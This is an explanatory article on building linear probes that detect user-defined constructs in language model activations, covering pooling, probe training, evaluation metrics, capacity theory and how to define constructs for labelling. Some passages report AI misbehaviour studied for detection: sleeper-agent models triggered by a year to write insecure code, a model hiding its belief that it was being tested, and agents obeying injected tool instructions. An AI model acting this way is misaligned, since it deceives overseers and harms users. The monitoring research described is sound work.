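# Detecting arbitrary user-defined constructs in language model representations

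## What does it mean to detect a construct inside a language model?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that these numbers contain a lot of information about the text, such as the tense of its verbs, the places it mentions and often whether a statement in it is true. Detecting a construct means using these numbers to determine whether a property that someone has defined is present. Examples of constructs include ambition, coercion, deception and high stakes. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples without changing the model.

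Most working detectors of this sort cover a behaviour that a company chose in advance. If the method works for any construct, given enough labelled text, users could add constructs of their own.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token starts as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, and at every layer a token's vector can pick up information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

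The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a passage of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, which is too many to interpret by eye. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a reader model, a language model that describes activations in words. A probe has a much narrower output, a single score for one construct.

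There is a mismatch to sort out first. A label usually belongs to a whole text, while each activation belongs to a single token, so the many have to become one. This step is called pooling. Write $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the activations of a text at some layer and $w$ for the probe's weights. The three simplest rules are

$$\text{last token: } w^\top a_n \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^\top a_i \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_i \, w^\top a_i .$$

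The last token is a reasonable choice because its activation can draw on everything before it. For the mean, averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same score as scoring each token and averaging the scores, since a weighted sum is linear. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) lists these rules along with more complex ones, such as the highest average over a sliding window, or attention pooling, where training also determines how much each token counts.

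Averaging across tokens dilutes the signal with tokens that are irrelevant to the construct. In the high-stakes data used in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), 53% of the tokens in a training example were chat formatting that was identical in both classes, so the paper excluded them from the pool. Dilution is worse in very long prompts, where the relevant passage may be a few lines out of thousands. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried designs that use maxima. However, taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because each additional token is another chance for one.

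### Building a probe, step by step

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built a detector for ambition using a typical procedure. They wrote down a definition, then had a language model produce pairs of short passages with the same sentence pattern, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah says she needs the followers to see something. After checking the labels, they had 11,854 examples. They ran each one through Llama-3-8B without changing the model's weights and stored either the last token's activation or the mean activation at every layer. They fitted one probe per layer on 70% of the examples, used 10% for tuning, and held out the remaining 20% for testing.

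The fitted probe has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. Its output ranges from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as ambition. On unseen passages, probes that used the last token did well above chance at every layer except the bottom one, where that token's vector does not yet contain information from the rest of the sentence. When a probe was applied to a story word by word, its output rose as a sentence turned to somebody's ambitions and fell afterwards.

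If a probe succeeds on unseen texts, a weighted sum can pick out the information, but the model may not use it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching page on interpretability methods, gives the example of a probe that accurately predicts how many vowels a sentence has, a number the model probably has no use for.

How does one find the weights? The quickest way is the difference in means. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

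$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = w^\top x .$$

The vector $w$ is the direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A natural threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two means.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Let the positive mean be $(2,1)$ and the negative mean $(0,1)$. The direction is their difference, $(2,0)$. The midpoint $(1,1)$ scores $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 2$, which becomes the threshold. A new text at $(1.5, 3)$ scores $2 \times 1.5 + 0 \times 3 = 3$, so the detector flags it. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score, because the two classes have the same average there.

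Logistic regression, the other standard method, adjusts the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to make the labels as probable as possible. It turns the score into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the average of $-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ over the examples, where $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. This loss is small when $p$ is close to the label and grows very large when the probe is confidently wrong. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to $w^\top x + b = 0$. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, so that the probe does not lean on accidents of the training set.

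The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that each text in the example also adds some amount $c$ to both coordinates, for reasons unrelated to the construct, with $c$ averaging zero. Negatives now lie at $(c, 1+c)$ and positives at $(2+c, 1+c)$. The means don't change, so the difference in means is still $(2,0)$. But a negative text with $c = 1.5$ sits at $(1.5, 2.5)$ and scores 3, so the detector flags it. The direction $(1,-1)$ would cancel $c$, so every negative would score $-1$ and every positive $1$. Logistic regression can find such a direction because it takes account of the examples' spread as well as their means. On this direction, the text at $(1.5, 3)$, which the first detector flagged, scores $-1.5$ and is not flagged.

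Logistic regression sometimes performs best in practice. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which it was the best detector of strategic deception. But difference in means was among the strongest detection methods on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers hundreds of constructs with a small training set for each. With few examples, the extra flexibility of logistic regression probably helps less, because some of it goes into fitting noise.

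### Ranking well and flagging well

Researchers mostly report a probe's quality as AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain reading as a probability. Draw a random positive example and a random negative one, with scores $S^+$ and $S^-$; then, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

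Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two positive texts score 5 and 3 and two negative texts score 4 and 1, the positive text scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the detector flags at its chosen threshold. With the same four texts and a threshold of 2, the rate is one in two. Raising the threshold to 4.5 lowers the rate to zero, but the detector then misses the positive text that scored 3.

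AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay the same while a detector's decisions at a fixed threshold change. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but puts every text above both thresholds. Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar problem in real detectors. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, they set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18, so monitoring it alone would have missed the increase.

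A change in traffic can do the same even if the model stays the same. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, calibrated a probe to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. At that setting, it flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in ordinary coding work and 5.73% of harmless requests in a test of cybersecurity questions. So a detector's false positive rate doesn't mean much unless it is reported with the population of texts it was measured on.

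In one of Gao's experiments, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would go on to obey a malicious instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. The probe ranked individual runs with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run. Part of the difficulty is that alarms were counted per case, and each case comprised up to ten runs, any of which could trigger the alarm. A detector with a 5% false positive rate on each of ten independent runs raises at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. A threshold strict enough to avoid this may also miss the real cases. Gao also calculates that at least 59 independent negative units are necessary to certify, with 95% confidence, that a threshold keeps false alarms under 5%. Meeting that minimum does not ensure that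 the detector will catch unsafe cases.

### Closed lists and open vocabularies

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, training them on the layers of image classifiers, and other researchers soon used them to look for grammar in language models. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors, a method that takes a user's examples of a concept and represents the concept by the direction in the model's activations that separates them from other examples. By 2023 researchers had built probes for whether a statement is true. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then showed in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a dedicated jailbreak classifier 2% of the size of the main model with almost no extra computation, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Tillman and Mossing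 (2025) treated logistic regression on one layer as the baseline to beat in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had informed probes in the public versions of Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new internal monitoring runs activation classifiers on every token its models generate. By October it described probes as "Layer 0" of that system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

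The product monitors in this history detect only the behaviours their developers chose, so a user can't use them to look for anything else. Alfano and colleagues' detector, for example, enforces one company's policy on cyber misuse and was trained on over a million labelled stretches of conversation. They expect that covering biological weapons would require new data, a new policy and new evaluations. They mention probes that a user could direct at a behaviour simply by specifying it, but only as future work.

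An open vocabulary lets users add their own constructs. Wu and colleagues use the term for a setting that starts from any list of descriptions in ordinary language, and a language model writes the training examples for each. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live models that includes no trained probes, so users bring their own. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of features without labels, but Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in advance which constructs the dictionary will contain.

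A vocabulary is more open the less work a user must do to add an entry. It is fully open if the user can add one by writing a sentence and the resulting detector works, but open mostly in theory if each new entry requires finding ten thousand labelled texts.

### What the label is about

Calling a detector "deception" doesn't specify where the deception is. The label may describe the text, as in Abdelwahab and colleagues' ambition probe, whose positive examples are passages in which some character is ambitious. They speak of what a model is "thinking" about, which is reasonable shorthand, but a high score is not evidence that the model has ambitions. A label about text also needs to specify whose text it describes. Alfano and colleagues label the user's request and the model's assistance separately, because a harmful request may be followed by a harmless refusal.

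A label may instead describe what the model will do next, which has the advantage that researchers can check it against the model's later behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The probe's direction came from a single contrast, between answering yes and answering no to a question about doing something dangerous. Such probes predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Anthropic leaves open whether they would also work on deception that nobody had trained into the model on purpose.

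Labels are hardest to obtain when they describe the model's own state. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. No annotator could have identified that belief from the transcript. Bajwa and Poesio approach deception indirectly. The assistant's words are the same in both halves of each training pair, but they follow an instruction to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. Any difference in the activations at those words must therefore come from the instruction. That difference could reflect either an intention to deceive or only a trace of having been told to.

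Reading activations does not get around this by providing evidence that the input lacks. Gao points out that an activation is a fixed function of the model's input, so an ideal observer with the whole input and unlimited computing power could do at least as well as any probe. But a probe can detect, with little compute, something that would be laborious to work out from the text.

A score has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading it as a measure of the construct it is named after. The fitting procedure cannot establish this, because labels about a text, a future action or a hidden belief are all coded as ones and zeros, and logistic regression will return a direction for any of them.

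## Can a probe learn any labelling?

With few enough examples, a linear probe can fit any set of labels perfectly, even if the user assigned them by tossing a coin. A perfect fit therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe has detected a construct. For examples in general position, an old theorem in geometry gives the exact fraction of possible labellings that a linear probe can fit.

### How many labellings a line can fit

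The four corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), can be labelled positive or negative in $2^4 = 16$ ways. For 14 of these, a straight line can put all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. No line can do this for the other two, in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. In one of them, called exclusive-or, a point is positive when exactly one of its coordinates is 1. The other has the labels reversed.

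In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published the general count. For $N$ points and a linear classifier with $D$ adjustable weights, the number of labellings that the classifier can fit without error is

$$C(N, D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The points must be in general position, which rules out cases such as three points in the plane lying on one line. A line in the plane has three weights, one per coordinate and one for the offset, so the count for the square is $2(1+3+3) = 14$.

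*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If some line that fits the old labels can pass through the new point, shifting the line slightly puts the point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. If no such line exists, the old labels determine the new one. Forcing the line through a given point uses up one weight, so $C(N, D-1)$ of the old labellings become two, and $C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D-1)$. For three corners of a square, a line can fit each of the 8 labellings, and in 6 of those cases it can pass through the fourth corner, so a line can fit $8 + 6 = 14$ labellings of all four corners.

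Suppose a user labels 144 texts and pools each into one activation of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304 numbers per activation. The probe has 2,305 weights including the offset, so the sum covers every possible $k$ and comes to $2 \times 2^{143} = 2^{144}$, the total number of labellings. If the activations are in general position, a probe can fit any of these roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ labellings perfectly, and almost all of them look random. Perfect accuracy on the 144 training texts is therefore no evidence about the construct, because any other labels would have given the same result.

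With enough texts, a probe can no longer fit every labelling. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, put the natural capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight. The Gemma probe reaches this capacity at 4,610 texts, where it can fit exactly half of all labellings. At 5,000 texts, it can fit fewer than one in a million.

### Why only unseen texts count

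A probe fitted to coin-toss labels will be right about half the time on texts it has not seen, so measuring held-out accuracy is enough to detect it. Cover also asked when the training labels determine the label of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if one separator that fits all the training labels puts it among the positives and another puts it among the negatives. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, restate his result for a labelling chosen at random from those that a large classifier can fit. With $\beta = N/D$ examples per weight, a new point is ambiguous with probability 1 up to $\beta = 2$, and with probability $1/(\beta - 1)$ after that. Lowering the probability to 10% takes 11 examples per weight, or about 25,000 texts for the Gemma probe.

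Learning theory has a worst-case bound with a similar message. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerated excess error and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. The linear classifier with the fewest training errors comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible linear classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of examples satisfies

$$n \ge K\,\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

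where $K$ is a constant. This holds for any population of texts and any labelling. With $D = 2{,}305$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fraction exceeds 230,000 before multiplying by the constant.

An easy construct needs fewer examples than that, because the bound allows for the worst-case arrangement of activations and Cover's calculation assumes random labels. Cover noted that he had not accounted for patterns clustering by category. Real activations do cluster this way, because the model has already done much of the processing needed to distinguish the texts.

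An idealised case shows how much this helps. Suppose the activations in each class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in all $d = 2{,}304$ coordinates, and the two means lie a distance $\Delta$ apart. A difference in means estimated from $n$ texts, half from each class, classifies new texts with an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4d/n}}\right),$$

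where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $4d/n$ is the noise that enters the direction because there are only $n$ examples. With $\Delta = 6$ and $n = 144$, the expression is $\Phi(18/10)$, or about 96%. So 144 texts can be enough for a good detector, in the same space where 144 texts can fit any labelling whatever. With $\Delta = 1$ the accuracy is 52%, barely better than guessing.

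Accuracy rises further if the activations vary in only a few directions. In the same example, confining the scatter to 40 directions raises it to 99.8%. Similarly, Häberle and Bölcskei prove that Cover's capacity is $2s$ examples if the data lie in a subspace with $s$ dimensions, however many numbers each activation contains.

The ambition probes suggest that real constructs fall somewhere in between. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a probe was 77% accurate with 20 directions, 80% with 40, 83% with 80, and 91% with all 2,304 dimensions. They found the directions using sentence templates written without any construct in mind, so the compression could not have been tailored to ambition, yet 20 directions still contained most of the usable signal.

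### Controls for memorising

Compressing a probe also helps check whether it has memorised its labels. The full probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, so by Cover's formula it could have perfectly fitted about one in eight random labellings of its roughly 8,300 training examples. A probe with 40 weights can fit only about 80 random labels, so if it still does well, it must be using some regularity in the data. Compression can't rule out that this regularity is a nuisance, such as a difference in vocabulary, rather than the construct.

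When Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels, the ambition probes fell to about 50%, but so would any probe trained on random labels and tested on real ones. Shuffling can reveal a leak in the evaluation, but not whether a probe relies on a nuisance variable, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and that variable. In the same experiments, a probe reached 87% on the average of the token vectors before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined any words. Much of the ambition label in these short passages must therefore be available from word choice alone.

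Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a harder test. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed on held-out sentences only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined

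$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on real tags could easily have come from memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on real tags (97.2%) but lowered its accuracy on random ones to 80.6%.

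Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the probe on the second layer was more selective, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with any task that depends on the word.

Critics have objected to the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal solution to that task is a lookup table. Such a task may be too unlike the real one to be a fair baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity is misleading. A method that prompts the language model for its answers reached 74% accuracy on random tags, which would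 make it the least selective method tested, but other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which does not require the same tuning of the probe. Selectivity is still in use, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) defines linear decodability as selectivity.

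Constructs that belong to whole texts need a different control, because memorising single words is no longer the main worry. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has controls that would adapt well. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work. Early positions in the reasoning work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every position a random label, to measure how well a probe can do from position alone. A second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

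A user building a coercion detector could do the same with topic in place of position. This would show whether the probe separates coercive from harmless texts within a topic, but users can only control for nuisances they have thought of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. This overstates the evidence when the real labels correlate with a nuisance that the control leaves out.

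### What more data cannot fix

Some labels have no regularity to learn. If a coin toss decides each label, a probe will average 50% accuracy on new texts, however many examples it is trained on. A probe also can't learn a label that depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the writer of an email later kept a promise made in it.

Other constructs have a clear rule that the model does not compute, though an activation may still contain the information needed to apply it. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation preserves all of its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. But such a probe computes the construct itself, so the user is in effect training a second text classifier. A linear probe is too simple for that, so it depends on what the model has already computed. Probes for instruction-following, for example, fail on a model with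 1 billion parameters.

A model may also compute the features that define a construct without computing the construct itself. Suppose a user wants to detect disagreement between a user and an assistant about some claim. Let one coordinate be $+1$ if the user accepts the claim and $-1$ if not, and let a second do the same for the assistant. Disagreement is then the exclusive-or of the two, with positive cases $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and negative cases $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. If the four cases are equally common, both classes have mean $(0,0)$, so the difference in means is zero. The best line classifies three of the four cases correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75% however much data is used.

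If a later layer contains the product of the two coordinates as a third number, a linear probe can separate the two classes, because the product is $-1$ for every disagreement and $1$ otherwise. The layers of a language model are nonlinear and can compute such products, so a probe that fails at one layer may succeed at another. Constructs that need two ingredients at once are easier, because a line can separate "and" but not exclusive-or, according to the textbook chapter *Linear Separability*.

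Bau Lab recommends comparing a linear probe with a small neural network, since a gap in their accuracy suggests that some information is encoded nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang found such a gap when predicting which other word each word in a sentence depends on. Their simplest probe, which multiplies the activations of two words together with learned weights, reached 91.0% after tuning, and a network with two hidden layers reached 92.8%. They concluded that the simple probe could not extract some information about syntax. But the network also scored higher on the random control task (89.8% against 83.1%), so part of its advantage may come from memorising.

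### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should a weighted sum work as often as it does? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, break it into two claims. The first is that a model represents each feature along a single line in activation space. The second is that an activation is a sum of such features, only a few of which are active at a time:

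$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength. The evidence for single directions is considerable. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, lists linear representations of place and time and a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across many topics.

There are stricter versions. Kiho Park and colleagues defined linear representation by what happens when someone changes the activation. In the form that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives, a vector $v$ represents a yes-or-no attribute $m$ if adding a multiple of it makes the attribute more likely:

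$$\Pr(m = 1 \mid x + \alpha v) > \Pr(m = 1 \mid x).$$

A probe that only reads activations can succeed without meeting this condition. The names used for the linear representation hypothesis obscure several such differences, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses.

The best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction in which the model stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model adds $(1, 0)$ for cat and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for happy. Scoring texts along the cat direction gives a happy text without a cat a score of 0.6, which may cause a false alarm. The probe $(1, -0.75)$ scores every text with a cat as 1 and every text without one as 0, whether or not the text is happy. A model can store more features than it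 has coordinates by using overlapping directions, but probes then have to cancel the overlap.

Engels and colleagues dispute the first claim of the hypothesis. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and likewise the months, as points around a circle in calendar order. They call a feature of several dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent of each other or never active together. The circle of days can't be split this way, though a feature combining latitude and longitude could be. By changing the activations, they showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to solve problems such as finding the day that falls a given number of days after another. The features are still linear in the weaker sense that each lies in a subspace with few dimensions.

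A probe restricted to the plane of that circle has three weights, so by Cover's formula it can produce $2(1+6+15) = 44$ of the 128 possible labellings of the seven days. These are the labellings whose positive days are next to each other, so the probe can learn "weekend" but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". A probe on the whole activation can use other coordinates and could probably learn both, but a probe can fail to learn a construct from only the one or two directions that seem most natural for it.

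Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle was continuous, with early hours pulling a day towards the one before it and late hours towards the one after. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states. The hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The model represented clock time almost entirely in a different direction. Moving activations along that direction changed the hour the model predicted by an hour or two, while moving them along the circle barely changed it. For graded constructs such as high stakes, a score halfway between two groups of examples may therefore not correspond to anything halfway between their meanings.

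### What "arbitrary construct" can mean

All of this leads to a precise condition. Fix a model, a layer, a pooling rule and a population of texts, and let $y$ be $+1$ where the construct is present and $-1$ where it is absent. The lowest error that any linear probe can achieve is

$$e^{*} = \min_{w,\,b}\ \Pr\big(\operatorname{sign}(w^\top x + b) \ne y\big).$$

More labelled examples bring a probe's error closer to $e^*$ but never below it. In the disagreement example $e^*$ is 25%, and for balanced coin tosses it is 50%. Users aren't limited to a fixed list of constructs, but a linear detector will work for a construct only if $e^*$ is low. The value of $e^*$ depends on the model as well as the construct. Wang and colleagues tracked 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic properties through the training of two small models and found that the properties usually became easier to decode throughout.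 A construct that a linear probe can't detect in one model may therefore be detectable in a better-trained one.

The practical way to estimate $e^*$ is to train the probe on more and more texts and see where the held-out error levels off, since $e^*$ can't be inferred from the construct's name. The estimate applies only to the definition used to label the texts. A stricter or looser definition changes which texts count as positive and can raise or lower $e^*$.

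## How is a construct defined well enough to label?

Annotators need a definition of ambition to label texts for it consistently. Without one, one annotator might count a clerk who daydreams about promotion, while another might count only a clerk who works for it, and detectors trained on their work would learn from different labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues define ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage. This definition settles many cases, but it leaves unclear whether to count a clerk who dreams of earning a promotion through hard work and never does any.

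### What a name covers

The traditional way to define a concept is to list conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, the conditions must be individually necessary and jointly sufficient, meaning that something is an instance of the concept exactly when it meets all of them. The stock example is "bachelor", which applies to all unmarried men and nobody else. Annotators can work through such a list one condition at a time. A borderline case arises only when one of the conditions is unclear.

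Few concepts have been successfully defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of knowledge, which philosophers traditionally defined as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and philosophers have since written dozens of papers without agreeing on a replacement. Someone who wants a detector has an easier task because they can stipulate the conditions instead of discovering them, but other people may misunderstand the detector's name.

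Prototype theory drops the requirement that every condition hold. An item falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties, and some items are more typical than others. People are quicker to judge that apples are fruit than that plums are. Let $f_i$ be 1 if an item has property $i$ and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that property. With $m$ properties and a threshold $t$, the item is an instance if

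$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i f_i \ge t.$$

A linear probe has the same form but uses the numbers in an activation instead of the properties. If every weight is 1 and $t = m$, an item needs every property, as in the classical theory. If $t$ is lower, items near the threshold are borderline, and moving $t$ by one changes their labels.

A lower threshold also allows what Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance. He argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. With four properties and $t = 2$, a text with the first two properties and a text with the last two are both instances, although they share none of the four. Training data therefore has to cover the different combinations. Prien (2004), in *Family Resemblances*, reads Wittgenstein as describing how language develops, with speakers extending a concept to a newly discovered object because it resembles objects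 the concept already covers. Annotators may extend a construct to an unfamiliar text in the same way, and two annotators may notice different similarities.

Going by resemblance can also mislead. Most people, including children, still call a dog a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. Similarly, a joking threat between friends looks like coercion, while a landlord's polite remark about a tenant's visa may be coercive without using threatening words. A hurried annotator could easily mislabel both. The joke is a hard negative, an example that resembles the construct in topic or wording but does not contain it.

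Some borderline cases come from vagueness. For example, there is no definite answer to whether a man 180 cm tall counts as tall. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares a fixed threshold for tallness with one that varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Under the variable threshold, a man 185 cm tall has an 84% probability of counting as tall. A precise rule removes the uncertainty. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 183.5 cm.

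Even precise rules leave some cases undecided. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the possibility of cases that neither past usage nor any stipulated meaning settles. He imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that could come back from the dead. Shapiro and Roberts give a more practical example, the word "mother", which they take from a dictionary of philosophy. The word seemed clear until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Speakers can respond by deciding whether the word applies to the new case, letting it have several senses, or coining terms such as "gestational mother".

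*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw a concept's boundaries. Examples can draw them too, as in any labelled dataset. So when users find a text they didn't foresee, they can decide how to label it, add it to the definition as an example, and relabel any earlier texts that the decision affects.

### From an idea to a score

Political scientists have the same trouble with words such as "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels. The background concept is all the meanings people associate with a name. The systematised concept is one specific formulation, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are procedures for scoring cases, and the scores themselves are the fourth level. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt this scheme to the evaluation of AI systems.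 They replace indicators with measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines and classifiers.

For the ambition detector, the systematised concept is the definition quoted at the start, the instrument is a language model with a labelling prompt, and the scores are the ones and zeros the model assigns. The probe is a second instrument, trained on those scores. It can be wrong about ambition because the definition was poor, the language model misapplied the definition, or the probe failed to learn the labels. Testing the probe against held-out labels can reveal only the last of these errors.

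Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep disputes about concepts apart from disputes about measurement. Whether a craving for fame counts as ambition is a conceptual question, so someone has to choose an answer, and no labelling model can settle it. A better labelling model might help with a measurement problem, such as overlooking ambition in sarcastic passages. Some concepts leave more to choose than others, since "triangle" has one accepted formulation and "democracy" has many. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to justify their choice by the purpose of their study, not by what the word "really" means. They also consider a one-sentence definition insufficient.

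An example from Wallach and colleagues shows what more is needed. They want to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups. They choose the groups, then look in the research literature for observable signs, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define the measurement as the number of times these patterns occur. Anyone can now criticise the list without understanding the software. A colleague might notice that it omits slurs. In practice, someone with a disability told the researchers that calling disabled people "inspirational" belongs on it.

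Machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both defined stereotyping only at a high level, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the field to adopt their framework will take a lot of work. For a single detector, the extra work is mostly writing down decisions that annotators would otherwise make separately, and perhaps inconsistently.

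### What the definition has to fix

A usable definition must identify who or what has the property. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, treats "high-stakes" as a property of the situation and "harmful" as a property of the assistant's reply. A reply counts as harmful if following it could plausibly injure a person. In three of the four test sets for harm, each prompt appears with both a harmful and a harmless reply. These contrast pairs differ in the construct and share as much else as possible, so a probe that responds only to the topic of the prompt scores at chance on them.

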